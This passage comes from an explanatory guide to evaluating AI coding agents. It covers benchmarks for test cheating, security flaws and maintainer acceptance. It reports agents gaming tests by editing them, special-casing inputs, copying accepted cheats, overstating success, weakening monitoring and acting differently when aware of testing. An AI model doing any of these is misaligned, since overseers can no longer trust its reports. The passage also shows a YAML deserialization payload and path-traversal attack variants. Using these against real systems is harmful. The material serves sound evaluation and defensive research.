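| Repository | Conflicting | Standard | 54% |
| Repository | Conflicting | Looser | 66% |
| Repository | Conflicting | Standard, plus a phrase that ends the run and calls for a person | 9% |
| Contest | One-off | Standard | 2.9% |
| Contest | Conflicting | Standard | 1% |
| Contest | Conflicting | Looser | 92% |

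On the conflicting repository tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 cheated 50% of the time and o3 49%. Letting models end the run with a set phrase cut o3's rate to 12% but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Models cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier, perhaps because an agent has to understand a repository before it can cheat in it.

The loosest prompt for the contest problems asked for code that followed the specification and passed all the tests. No code could do both, so an agent that passed the tests had followed half of the request. GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time with the next prompt, which didn't mention passing the tests. The standard prompt lowered GPT-5's rate to 1% and o3's to 33%.

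### Measurements from 2026

Newer models still cheat on impossible tasks, though less often. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the system card (a company's report on its tests of a new model) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of Anthropic's own impossible coding problems, and on 20.0% when the prompt discouraged cheating. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that they are less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished.

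OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that is closer to ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each redo the final step with simulated tools, and used a monitoring model to flag bad behaviour. The monitor raised a minor flag on 13.62% of Astra's tasks and 19.46% of Sol's, and a serious flag on 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of Sol's. These totals cover 11 kinds of misbehaviour, including reward hacking, which was less common with Astra than with Sol.

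Agents also cheat on tasks they could solve honestly. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, collects several cases. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts on an early version of MirrorCode. Cursor had a model review 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro tasks by Claude Opus 4.8, and the reviewing model classified 63% of the successes as the result of looking up a known fix. Code obtained that way may work, but the score no longer measures whether the agent can write it.

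*SpecBench* (2026) measures cheating on solvable tasks by comparing agents' results on two sets of tests. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden ones combine the same features as a user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. One agent's 2,900-line "compiler" was a table of stored answers to the test inputs.

The SpecBench gap was larger for smaller models, whereas ImpossibleBench found that more capable models generally cheated more. A likely reason is that the SpecBench gap also includes honest mistakes in combining features, and weaker models make more of those. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) avoids counting honest mistakes by leaving a solution or the hidden tests where an agent can find them and detecting when it opens them. Every detected case is real cheating, but agents may also cheat in ways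 the benchmark doesn't detect, so its rates are lower bounds.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments (the design and analysis were fixed in advance) with 20,111 agents. The tasks were ImpossibleBench contest problems with one wrong expected value. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to write "ABORT" and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Most of the agents (16,129) ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

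When working alone, 7% of the agents cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's code, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. In a further experiment, Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

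Rejecting cheats only partly stopped other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved just 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted.

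Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. However, this result rests on only one of the two problems the networks worked on, because none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the other.

The other OpenAI models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw one. That ranking may not hold in other settings. According to Vaid, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

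These tasks resemble ordinary coding in some ways. Agents on real projects also read one another's accepted code, and the audits of SWE-Bench Pro show that wrong tests are common, at least in benchmarks. But contest problems are short and self-contained, and the agents had nobody to ask about the faulty test. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results show more about how cheating spreads than about how often it begins.

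### What an evaluator can check

Several checks catch cheating or show that the grader itself is faulty, and each has gaps.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the unchanged code, which must fail | Tests that pass without any work | Tests that accept the wrong change |
| Grade the reference solution, which must pass | Impossible tasks and broken environments | Tests that reject other correct solutions |
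| Use hidden tests | Code that works only on the visible inputs | Copied answers, and whether a failure is a cheat or a mistake |
| Restore the test files before grading | Passes that depended on edited tests | Special cases in the program, and other files the agent added |
| Read the patch | Special cases for test inputs, and skipped or weakened tests | Cheats with a plausible excuse |

The first two checks are control runs, which take little compute because they need no model. Zhong and colleagues ran both on their altered repository tasks, where the unchanged code and the original fix should both fail. They removed 8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones because at least one of the two passed. Without these controls, they would have counted some honest patches as cheats. They had no reference solutions for the contest problems, so the cheating rates for those problems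 lack this safeguard. A useful extra control is to submit a known cheat, such as the function at the start of this section, and confirm that the grader rejects it.

Hiding the tests lowered cheating on ImpossibleBench to almost zero, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. A compromise is to show the agent some tests and grade it on others. Making the tests read-only and restoring them before grading worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mostly by editing tests, but these measures can't stop an agent from writing special cases into the program.

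Even if the grader restores the test files, other files the agent added can change the reported results if they are left in place. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) found this weakness in SWE-bench. A safer grader starts from a clean copy of the repository, transfers only the changes to the program itself, and records the results somewhere the submitted code can't reach.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by the Qwen team at Alibaba, lists signs of cheating to look for in a patch. They include conditions that mention sample inputs, expected text or local file paths, and changes to the tests or their stored results. Models can detect some cheating, but not reliably. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 86–89% of the cheats on ImpossibleBench's contest problems, but only 42–65% on its repository tasks.

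The monitor missed one case in a Django task that asked for two outdated option names to be replaced. The altered test required the old name to take precedence over the new one if a user supplied both. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and described it as backward compatibility, and the monitor accepted the explanation. A reader should therefore compare the code's behaviour with the request before reading the agent's reasons. Finding copied solutions requires the log of what the agent opened and searched for, because the patch doesn't show the copying.

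### What the rates mean

People disagree about whether these rates reflect unnatural tests or a habit that also appears in real work. OpenAI warns that it chose tests to provoke misleading reports about coding work, and that it does not expect the rates to match those in production. ImpossibleBench gives some support to the first explanation. An agent with contradictory instructions has to break one of them, and changing the prompt cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%.

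Rogero argues that cheating is not limited to tests. He cites the research organisation Transluce, which analysed real coding sessions and found that agents often overstated their success or weakened monitoring and review. Nearly 2% of the sessions were severe cases. This is evidence of dishonest work in general, not of code written to fit tests. The cheating on MirrorCode and SpecBench is more direct evidence of that, since those tasks have honest solutions.

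Instructions don't always help either. In a 2025 METR experiment that Rogero cites, agents cheated 80% of the time, with or without "Please do not cheat" in the prompt. Telling the agent how to stop and report the problem seems to work better than only forbidding cheating, as it did in Matter's experiments with faked packages. But Vaid's agents were given both instructions and still copied cheats that had been accepted.

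Vaid's results suggest that the effect of seeing a cheat can be short-lived. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

Rates measured in tests can also be too low, because a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of OpenAI's simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original work, which came from a mix of models. But when OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

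ImpossibleBench is best read as a measure of what an agent does when it can't pass the tests honestly. How much this matters on a real project depends on how often agents can't pass honestly there. If 5% of a team's tasks have a wrong test and the agent cheats on half of them, it cheats on 2.5% of all tasks, in addition to any cheating on tasks with sound tests. These studies measure how agents behave when a test is wrong, but not how often a working team's tests are wrong.

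## Testing whether code is secure

Code can pass fair tests and still be insecure. Version 4 of `report_lines`, for example, gives an attacker access to files outside the reports folder. Functional tests miss flaws like this because they only use inputs that an ordinary user would send.

A security test also has a different form. A functional test states what the program should return, while a security test states something that must not happen:

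```python
def test_ordinary_name():
    (REPORTS / "may.txt").write_text("alpha\nbeta\n")
    assert report_lines("may.txt") == ["alpha", "beta"]

def test_outside_name():
    (REPORTS.parent / "secret.txt").write_text("marker")
    try:
        result = report_lines("../secret.txt")
    except Exception:
        return
    assert "marker" not in result
```

Version 4 passes the first test but fails the second. Version 5 passes both because it raises an error for the outside name. The second test only checks that the secret isn't revealed, so it would also accept a function that returned an empty list for that name.

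Testers usually label security tests with Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) numbers, which identify types of flaw. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) numbers identify individual flaws found in particular products. MITRE publishes the CWE Top 25, a yearly list of the most dangerous types. A benchmark that covers a CWE may have only one task of that type.

### Scanners, attacks and reviewers

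Static analysis for security usually traces data through a program. The scanner marks where untrusted data, such as a name typed by a visitor, enters the program and reports any route from there to a dangerous operation, such as opening a file. It can check a whole program, including code that no test reaches. In Version 4, it would follow `name` from the web request to `read_text` and report path traversal. But if it scanned only the function, it couldn't determine whether `name` came from a visitor or from a fixed list.

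A scanner that ignores the `relative_to` check could raise a false alarm on version 5. The data still flows from the request to `read_text`, and the code is safe only because `relative_to` stops the function before an unsafe read. According to Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025), all static analysers can raise false alarms and miss real flaws. Veracode sells a static analyser, and its engine does not track the order of statements or which branch the program takes.

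Some security tests only search the text of the code. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, found many of these in CVE-Factory, a collection of known vulnerabilities with tests. Some looked for a keyword in the file being repaired, so a program could pass by including the keyword in a comment, without fixing the flaw. Wu and colleagues rewrote the tests. As a control, they pasted the lines of the real fix into the vulnerable code as comments, and discarded any security test that this version passed.

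Running an attack against the program gives firmer evidence. If a request for a file outside the permitted folder returns a marker planted in that file, the program has a path traversal flaw. If the attack fails, you know only that the program resisted that attack. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) test for path traversal with plain names, names URL-encoded once or twice, backslashes and full paths. A program that checks for `..` before decoding the name would block the plain attack but let an encoded one through.

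The number of flaws found therefore depends on how thorough the attacks are. *BaxBench* (Vero et al., 2025) used human-written attacks on 28 kinds of web application. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025), which writes its attacks automatically, flagged more than twice as many AI-written solutions as insecure on the same 28 kinds. For 11 of them, it tested for the same flaw as BaxBench but more thoroughly, for example with more kinds of attack. A manual audit of its 71 attacks found only one unsound. Unlike BaxBench, however, it doesn't explicitly check for passwords stored as plain text.

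An attack can also fail for an irrelevant reason. In one of the applications that Sun and colleagues used, the attack on poorly protected credentials didn't register because another flaw already exposed the same data. Sometimes the program's output doesn't reveal the flaw. In *DUALGAUGE*, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe two programs that return nothing when given a dangerous file name. One rejects the name, while the other tries to open the file and fails. Patir and colleagues therefore have a language model read a trace of what each program did, though the model makes errors of its own.

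Expert reviewers can notice a missing rule that no scanner checks for, such as which customers may see which invoices, but they are slow and overlook things. Models are a cheaper substitute. Sun and colleagues took vulnerable code that agents had just written and asked the same agents whether it contained any bugs. The agents named the known flaw in 69.9% of cases. This is useful, but the experiment doesn't measure how often the agents would report a flaw in sound code.

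### Scoring security together with function

A program that does nothing or crashes on every call passes every security test. A security score therefore means little unless the same code also passes functional tests, so evaluators usually count only the tasks where the code passes both.

This happened by accident while Wu and colleagues were building their benchmark. They tested an "agent" that changed nothing on each of 762 tasks, expecting it to fail both sets of tests every time. It passed at least one set on eight tasks, mostly because the service couldn't start without the missing code, so no attack could reach it. They removed those eight tasks from the benchmark.

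Evaluators can also report the share of *working* solutions that are secure, but that figure ignores how many solutions work. Wu and colleagues found the same share, 24.5%, for two of the models they tested, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But GLM-5.3 wrote working code more often, so 21.3% of its attempts were both working and secure, compared with 18.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The joint score can also mislead, because faulty functional tests can reject secure code. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a list of security requirements before it wrote each of BaxBench's 28 applications. Among the working programs, the share that resisted every attack rose from 65% to 86%, but the joint score rose only from 17 applications to 18. With the requirements, the model failed functional tests on six applications that it had passed without them.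 Four of these failed because the code was stricter than the tests allowed. For example, one program required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used `pass1`.

Published results should therefore include the functional score next to the joint score for correctness and security. On the 307 tasks in *DUALGAUGE*, the best model wrote code that was both correct and secure less than 15% of the time. Its functional score was under 39%, so a large part of that failure was unrelated to security.

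### BaxBench as a baseline

In BaxBench, a model writes the whole server side of a small web application from a description of its functions. Its 392 tasks cover 28 applications, each in 14 programming frameworks. The best model in 2025, OpenAI's o1, wrote correct code for 62% of the tasks. On average, Vero et al. could break into around half of the correct programs each model wrote.

Claude Opus 4.5, released later that year, scored 56% on the joint measure of correctness and security, according to BaxBench results that Farinha quotes. That was almost as high as o1's score for correctness alone. When the prompt named the weaknesses that the tests check for, Opus 4.5's joint score rose to 69%. *AutoBaxBuilder* reports that running models inside agent harnesses helped slightly but did not close the gap between working and secure code.

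Farinha argues that a model may score low on security because it can't write the secure version or because it doesn't recognise that the task calls for it. The rise from 56% to 69% shows that the second reason explains some failures, because only the prompt changed. Naming the weaknesses is an unrealistic test, since a user who could list them all would hardly need the help. Code written with Farinha's own list, which came from a general security manual, resisted attacks about as well as code written with the weaknesses named. However, he wrote the manual himself, and each of his BaxBench experiments covered only 28 applications, with one attempt at each.

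### LSCBench

Wu and colleagues built their benchmark, LSCBench, from 150 real vulnerabilities. They took 115 from public CVE records, and security experts built the other 35 from flaws in their companies' Java code. For each one, the researchers removed the vulnerable code from the project and asked an agent to write it again. They did this three times, removing a function, a whole file, or a larger part of the repository, which gives 450 tasks in seven languages.

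The agent gets a description of what the code should do, with no mention of security. It can build and run the project but has no internet access. The grader then moves the agent's code to a clean copy of the project and runs hidden functional and security tests. The security tests are real attacks on the running program. Before using a task, the researchers checked that the original vulnerable code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, and that the repaired code passed both.

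Each of the six models attempted each task once, at its highest reasoning effort. Wu and colleagues then ran four of them again with one extra sentence in the prompt, asking for a secure implementation free of plausible vulnerabilities.

| Model | Functional | Functional and secure | Functional and secure, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | not run |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
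| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | not run |

Kimi-K3 had the highest functional score and the lowest joint score, so a leaderboard based on functional tests would have ranked the least secure model first. Claude Fable 5, the most secure model, left the vulnerability in 297 of its 410 working solutions. It wrote secure code at all three sizes of the same task for only 12% of the vulnerabilities.

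The reminder added between 15.6 and 21.5 percentage points for three of the four models and almost nothing for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It barely changed the functional scores. So these three models could have written secure code much more often than they did by default, although most of their attempts failed the joint test even with the reminder. Anyone who uses an agent can easily add such a sentence, and an evaluator should report whether the prompt included one.

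Task size had no consistent effect on security. When the task grew from a single function to the larger part of a repository, the joint score rose for three models and fell for three. The clearest change was GPT-5.6 Sol's rise from 20.0% to 30.7%. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to recreate the original structure, including its flaw, whereas an agent writing a module from scratch chooses its own structure.

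### A YAML import

One LSCBench task removes a file from a Java program that manages configurations. The missing code must accept an uploaded archive of files in YAML, a plain-text format for settings, and turn each one into a set of names and values. An ordinary entry looks like this:

```yaml
title: Home page
```

YAML also has tags, which tell the program reading the file what kind of object to create. An attacker can use one to name a Java class:

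```yaml
title: !!java.io.FileWriter ["/tmp/marker"]
```

Kimi-K3 read each file with `new Yaml().load(text)`, the default method of a common Java library. This call creates whatever object a tag in the file names. Here it creates a `FileWriter`, which creates a file on the server, so the attacker only has to upload settings to make this happen. Other classes allow more harmful attacks, and one of the hidden attacks made the server send a request to a machine the attacker chose.

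Kimi-K3 wrote its own tests and found that the code would falsely report success on a corrupt archive. It fixed the bug and submitted the code after 33 checks had passed, none of which used a malicious file. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four hidden security tests.

The code from Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol read the files with `SafeConstructor`, a setting of the same library that rejects such tags, and passed both sets of tests. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 made the same mistake as Kimi-K3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's file didn't compile because it called a method that doesn't exist.

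### Results by type of weakness

The table pools all six models, without the reminder.

| Type of weakness | What an attacker exploits | Vulnerabilities | Functional | Functional and secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | The program reads or writes outside the memory it should use | 24 | 77.5% | 34.3% |
| Path and file handling | A file name or upload reaches a forbidden place | 24 | 89.4% | 24.3% |
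| Injection | The program treats input as a command, a query or code | 40 | 86.4% | 23.9% |
| Deserialization | Uploaded data creates objects, as in the YAML import | 7 | 96.8% | 19.0% |
| Access control | A user reaches another user's data or functions | 24 | 91.7% | 18.3% |
| Input validation and limits | The program accepts values that it should refuse | 16 | 85.4% | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | The server fetches an address that the attacker chose | 7 | 89.7% | 2.4% |
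| Information exposure | The program reveals data that it should withhold | 8 | 88.2% | 0.7% |

The last two rows are based on few vulnerabilities, but nearly all attempts failed. Only 3 of 126 succeeded in one row and 1 of 144 in the other.

Wu and colleagues explain the order by where the defence comes from. Preventing a memory flaw often takes a check that a careful programmer would write anyway. In a C++ image library, the code had to follow a list of references that might be empty. Five of the six models checked for an empty list, apparently as routine programming rather than as a security measure, and so avoided the flaw. The sixth left the check out, and the program crashed on malformed images.

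For the vulnerabilities at the bottom of the table, the defence depends on a policy that nobody wrote down. One task concerned LocalAI, a program that runs AI models and can load them from an address the user supplies. An address that begins with `file://` makes the server read its own disk. The real fix works out the full path and checks that it is inside the models folder, as Version 5 does for reports. All six models worked out the full path but did not check that it was inside the folder. Information exposure and request forgery stayed near the bottom even when the prompt included the security reminder.

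Among injection vulnerabilities, models avoided putting user input into operating-system commands 34.7% of the time but avoided running it as code only 4.9% of the time. Scores by language ranged from 30.0% for C to 10.4% for PHP, but they are weak evidence of differences between the languages, because nearly all the C tasks concern memory safety and most of the PHP tasks concern vulnerability types on which models score lower.

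### How far to trust the 25%

LSCBench overstates how often agents fail on typical work because it uses difficult cases. It ranks CVE records by the size of the fix and of the repository, takes the hardest in each language, and includes only weakness types from the CWE Top 25. At least one human developer had already missed each vulnerability.

Tests based on public code can also be distorted by what a model has memorised. In an audit of 120 failed attempts, the experts found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the flaw, and that Claude Fable 5 did so even more literally. Memorisation can therefore lower a score here if the model remembers the version before the fix, whereas on SWE-bench it raises the score because the model remembers the fix. Models might write safer code for a new private project.

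Many of the researchers, including the corresponding author, work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen3.8-Max. That model helped to write the tests and drafted the task descriptions. Wu and colleagues see no sign that this gave it an advantage, because it came third on the joint score, but nobody knows where it would have ranked if another model had written the descriptions. The conflict of interest matters more for Qwen's rank than for the main result, because models from five other companies show the same gap.

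### Copying flaws from the surrounding code

Agents usually read a project before adding to it. Sun and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, tested whether security flaws in the existing code carry over into what the agents write. They ran two experiments in which they changed only how secure the existing code was.

In the first, agents wrote a new web application in a project that already contained others, none of which it depended on. Each agent did all 96 tasks with insecure neighbours, with secure neighbours and with none. Compared with no neighbours, insecure ones lowered the share of correct and secure applications by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. Flaws in the neighbours had little effect if they were of a type that couldn't occur in the new application.

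In the second, agents filled in a missing part of a real C or C++ project at the site of a known memory flaw. When similar code elsewhere in the project was unsafe rather than safe, the share of secure results was an average of 35.4 percentage points lower across five agents. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91.0% to 42.0%, and the smallest drop was 25.0 points.

The 3.4 figure compares insecure neighbours with none, while the 35.4 figure compares unsafe code with safe code, so 35.4 should be compared with 7.8 instead. That difference is still large. Sun and colleagues attribute it to the C and C++ tasks, which forced agents to rely on the surrounding code.

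The second experiment used only 20 pairs of tasks, which the researchers picked because similar code existed elsewhere in the same project. Its only test of functionality was whether the project built, so code that compiled but did the wrong thing could count as a success if the known attack didn't crash it. This probably raises both scores in a pair, so the difference between them is more reliable than the scores themselves.

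The gap in scores between safe and unsafe surroundings varied with the agents' instructions. In the second experiment, telling agents to follow the project's style, as many maintainers would, widened the gap for all five, to 55.0 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Warning them not to copy bugs narrowed it, as did a general request to follow good security practice. Even with that general request, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% with safe surroundings and 68.0% with unsafe ones.

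When asked to explain their vulnerable code, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed another part of the project with a similar flaw. They rarely volunteered a warning. Claude Opus 5.5 gave one in 11.8% of its final messages about vulnerable code, and three of the five agents never did. A reviewer can ask the agent for this explanation, then check the code it copied for the same flaw.

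### What Veracode measured

The best-known figure on the security of AI-generated code comes from Veracode, which sells tools for finding and fixing security flaws. Its report *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) found that models pass security tests only 56% of the time, compared with 55% in the first report, even though their syntax is now almost always valid.

The test has 80 tasks, five for each combination of four types of weakness and four languages. Each task is a single function with part of its body missing and a comment that describes the missing code. The model writes the missing code, and Veracode's own scanner checks the result (Veracode, *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update*, 2026).

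Several choices shape the 56%:

- Veracode picked the tasks because each one has both a secure and an insecure solution. Most code offers no such choice.
- It tested models on their own, without the tools and feedback that an agent has, and without a person reviewing the code.
- The prompts say nothing about security. LSCBench's results suggest that one sentence could raise the figure considerably, at least for some models.
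- It chose types of weakness on which its scanner is accurate. This is sensible for avoiding scanner errors, but it leaves out most of the types in LSCBench.
- It didn't check whether the code works. Veracode inspected a small sample by hand and found very few cases where code was secure only because it did nothing.

The average also combines very different results for different types of vulnerability. In 2026, according to Veracode, models passed 83% of the tasks on SQL injection, in which input changes a database query, and 87% of the tasks on weak cryptography. But they passed 15% on cross-site scripting, in which input becomes part of a web page and runs in other people's browsers, and 12% on log injection, in which input forges entries in a program's records. A test of only the first two types would have given an average of about 85%, compared with about 14% for only the last two.

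The low scores Veracode reports are partly a result of how it tests models. A safe database query is the right choice whatever the input, but to prevent cross-site scripting, a programmer has to know which values come from users. Veracode's tasks show only one function, so models "have no way of determining this information", according to its 2025 report. An agent could search the project to find out where a value came from, although agents with that ability still leave most flaws open on LSCBench.

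Since the four types have equal numbers of tasks, their pass rates should average out to the overall rate of 56%, but the four rates above average 49%. The averages for small, medium and large models are also lower, at 51%, 51% and 53%. The press release doesn't explain these differences, but the figures may cover different sets of models.

Veracode has used the same tasks throughout, so the trend in its scores is more useful than the scores themselves. The results are good evidence that newer models, given a bare request, have barely improved on these four weaknesses. Small changes in the scores mean little, though. Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) says that "even the best got worse" because the top score fell from 72% to 68%, but that is a difference of about three of the 80 tasks.

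The 44% failure rate is for code that involves a choice like those in the test, so it can't be applied to "half a codebase", as the same document does on the grounds that AI now writes roughly half of all committed code. Suppose a team's AI tools write 1,000 functions, and 100 of them involve such a choice. If the models choose wrongly 44% of the time, 44 functions have a flaw, or 4.4% of the total. The number of such choices could be higher or lower, but Veracode's test doesn't measure it. The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026) points out that Veracode has an obvious interest in raising alarm and published the report a week before a major security conference.

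### Why 25% and 56% can't be compared

The tests behind the two figures differ in almost every respect, so comparing the figures doesn't show that agents write less secure code than bare models, or that security has halved.

| | LSCBench | Veracode |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Real vulnerabilities, the hardest first | Short exercises on four weaknesses |
| Typical amount of code | About 90 to 2,500 lines | Part of one function |
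| What writes the code | An agent that can build and run the project | A model on its own |
| What counts as a pass | It works, and every attack fails | The code compiles, and the scanner finds no flaw |

Joint scoring accounts for almost none of the difference. Claude Fable 5 passed LSCBench's security tests on 25.3% of tasks and both sets of tests on 25.1%. The choice of tasks matters much more, as results for single types of weakness show. On SQL injection, models scored 83% in Veracode's test but 19.4% on LSCBench. On cross-site scripting, they scored 15% in Veracode's test and 31.5% on LSCBench. A likely reason for the gap on SQL injection is that the standard defence solves a textbook exercise, whereas the real cases had already got past developers who probably knew that defence.

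Security scores also depend on whether they count individual requirements or tests, or whole tasks. Amplifying, which studies the decisions that coding agents make, had two agents build the same web application in 12 sessions and attacked the results. Both met about 84% of the main security requirements. This figure isn't directly comparable to LSCBench's 25%, because LSCBench counts a task as secure only if every attack fails. In Farinha's experiment on some of the *DUALGAUGE* tasks, without extra requirements, the agent passed 77.4% of the individual security tests, but it passed all the tests for a task only 44.1% of the time.

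Benchmarks that resemble LSCBench give similar figures. Endor Labs, another security company, measured rates of 82.6% for functional code and 19.6% for secure code with Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code. The best system it had tested reached 29% for secure code. This agreement supports the finding that agents often leave known flaws open in difficult, security-sensitive code when nobody mentions security, but none of these figures is an estimate for ordinary code.

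That estimate would need three quantities: how often ordinary tasks offer a chance to introduce a flaw, how often the AI then introduces one, and how often review catches it. These benchmarks measure only the second, using only tasks that offer such a chance. To estimate the first two together, an evaluator could attack the code that agents write for a random sample of a team's real tasks. The sample would include many tasks with no security risk, which every benchmark here deliberately leaves out.

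## Judging whether a maintainer would accept the change

Version 5 of `report_lines` is correct and secure, but a maintainer would probably send it back because it duplicates a check the project already has. Functional and security tests would not detect that duplication. The direct way to learn whether a patch is mergeable is to have maintainers review it, as METR did in a study published in March 2026.

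### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR had compared test results with code review once before, in 2025, when its own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. This time it recruited four active maintainers by cold email. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. Those three projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

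The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches by five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. By METR's counts, 265 of these had passed the benchmark's tests, from 30 by the oldest model to 63 by the newest. The other 31 are probably failed patches that METR included to check the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written reference solutions that the three projects had already merged.

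The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of each repository in its old state. They knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. The patches arrived in waves, and no wave included two patches for the same task. For each patch, the maintainers either accepted it or requested changes, gave their main reason for a rejection, and estimated its progress towards being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if other reviewers rated their reviews highly.

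Unlike in ordinary review, the projects' automated checks could not run on such old versions, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any. This request favours the AI patches.

### Why 34% became 50%

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although their own projects had merged every one. Most of their objections seem to have been small, since they rated the patches 90% of the way to mergeable on average, and about 85% of them at least 80% of the way.

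METR therefore reports each score as a share of this human baseline. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The test scores need no adjustment, because all the reference solutions pass the tests.

This adjustment uses the earlier correction formula for benchmark scores, with a false-fail rate of 0.32 and a false-pass rate of zero. It assumes that reviewers reject good AI patches at the same rate as good human ones and never accept a bad patch.

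On average, the adjusted maintainer scores were 24.2 percentage points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps fix the averages behind them. If g is the share of attempts that passed the tests and m the share that maintainers accepted, then

g − m = 34.9 and g − m/0.68 = 24.2

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives m/0.68 − m = 10.7, so m is about 23% and g about 58%. The adjusted maintainer score is then about 33%.

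Maintainers accepted about 39% of the patches that had passed the tests, or 58% after the adjustment. METR summarizes this as roughly half of the passing patches not being mergeable, which is fair because the adjusted acceptance rate falls to about 51% if reviewers wrongly accept one unmergeable patch in ten. Wang and colleagues estimated that 11% of the patches accepted by the tests were wrong, but maintainers also reject code that works.

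The baseline is only 47 human patches, and METR's error margins leave out the uncertainty from that small sample. By the usual approximation, the true acceptance rate for human patches could be from about 55% to 81%. That would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points, a wide range but well above zero.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked 31 of these patches, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch, but it had not chosen the patches at random. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified suggests that unfair tests are more common than that. If maintainers would have accepted one in ten of the failed patches, the adjusted gap would shrink from 24 points to about 18.

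### What the maintainers objected to

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. Some patches did not fix the problem or had bugs of their own. Others fixed it but broke something else in the project. Most of the rest were rejected for poor code quality, such as being verbose or ignoring the project's standards.

The reasons patches failed varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed review far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without fixing the problem. They accepted Claude Opus 4's patches only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, although many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models, but its test results were similar, with 61 patches passing compared with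 60 for Claude Opus 4.

The gap between the test pass rate and the maintainer acceptance rate was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so pytest's larger gap could be due to a stricter project or a stricter reviewer.

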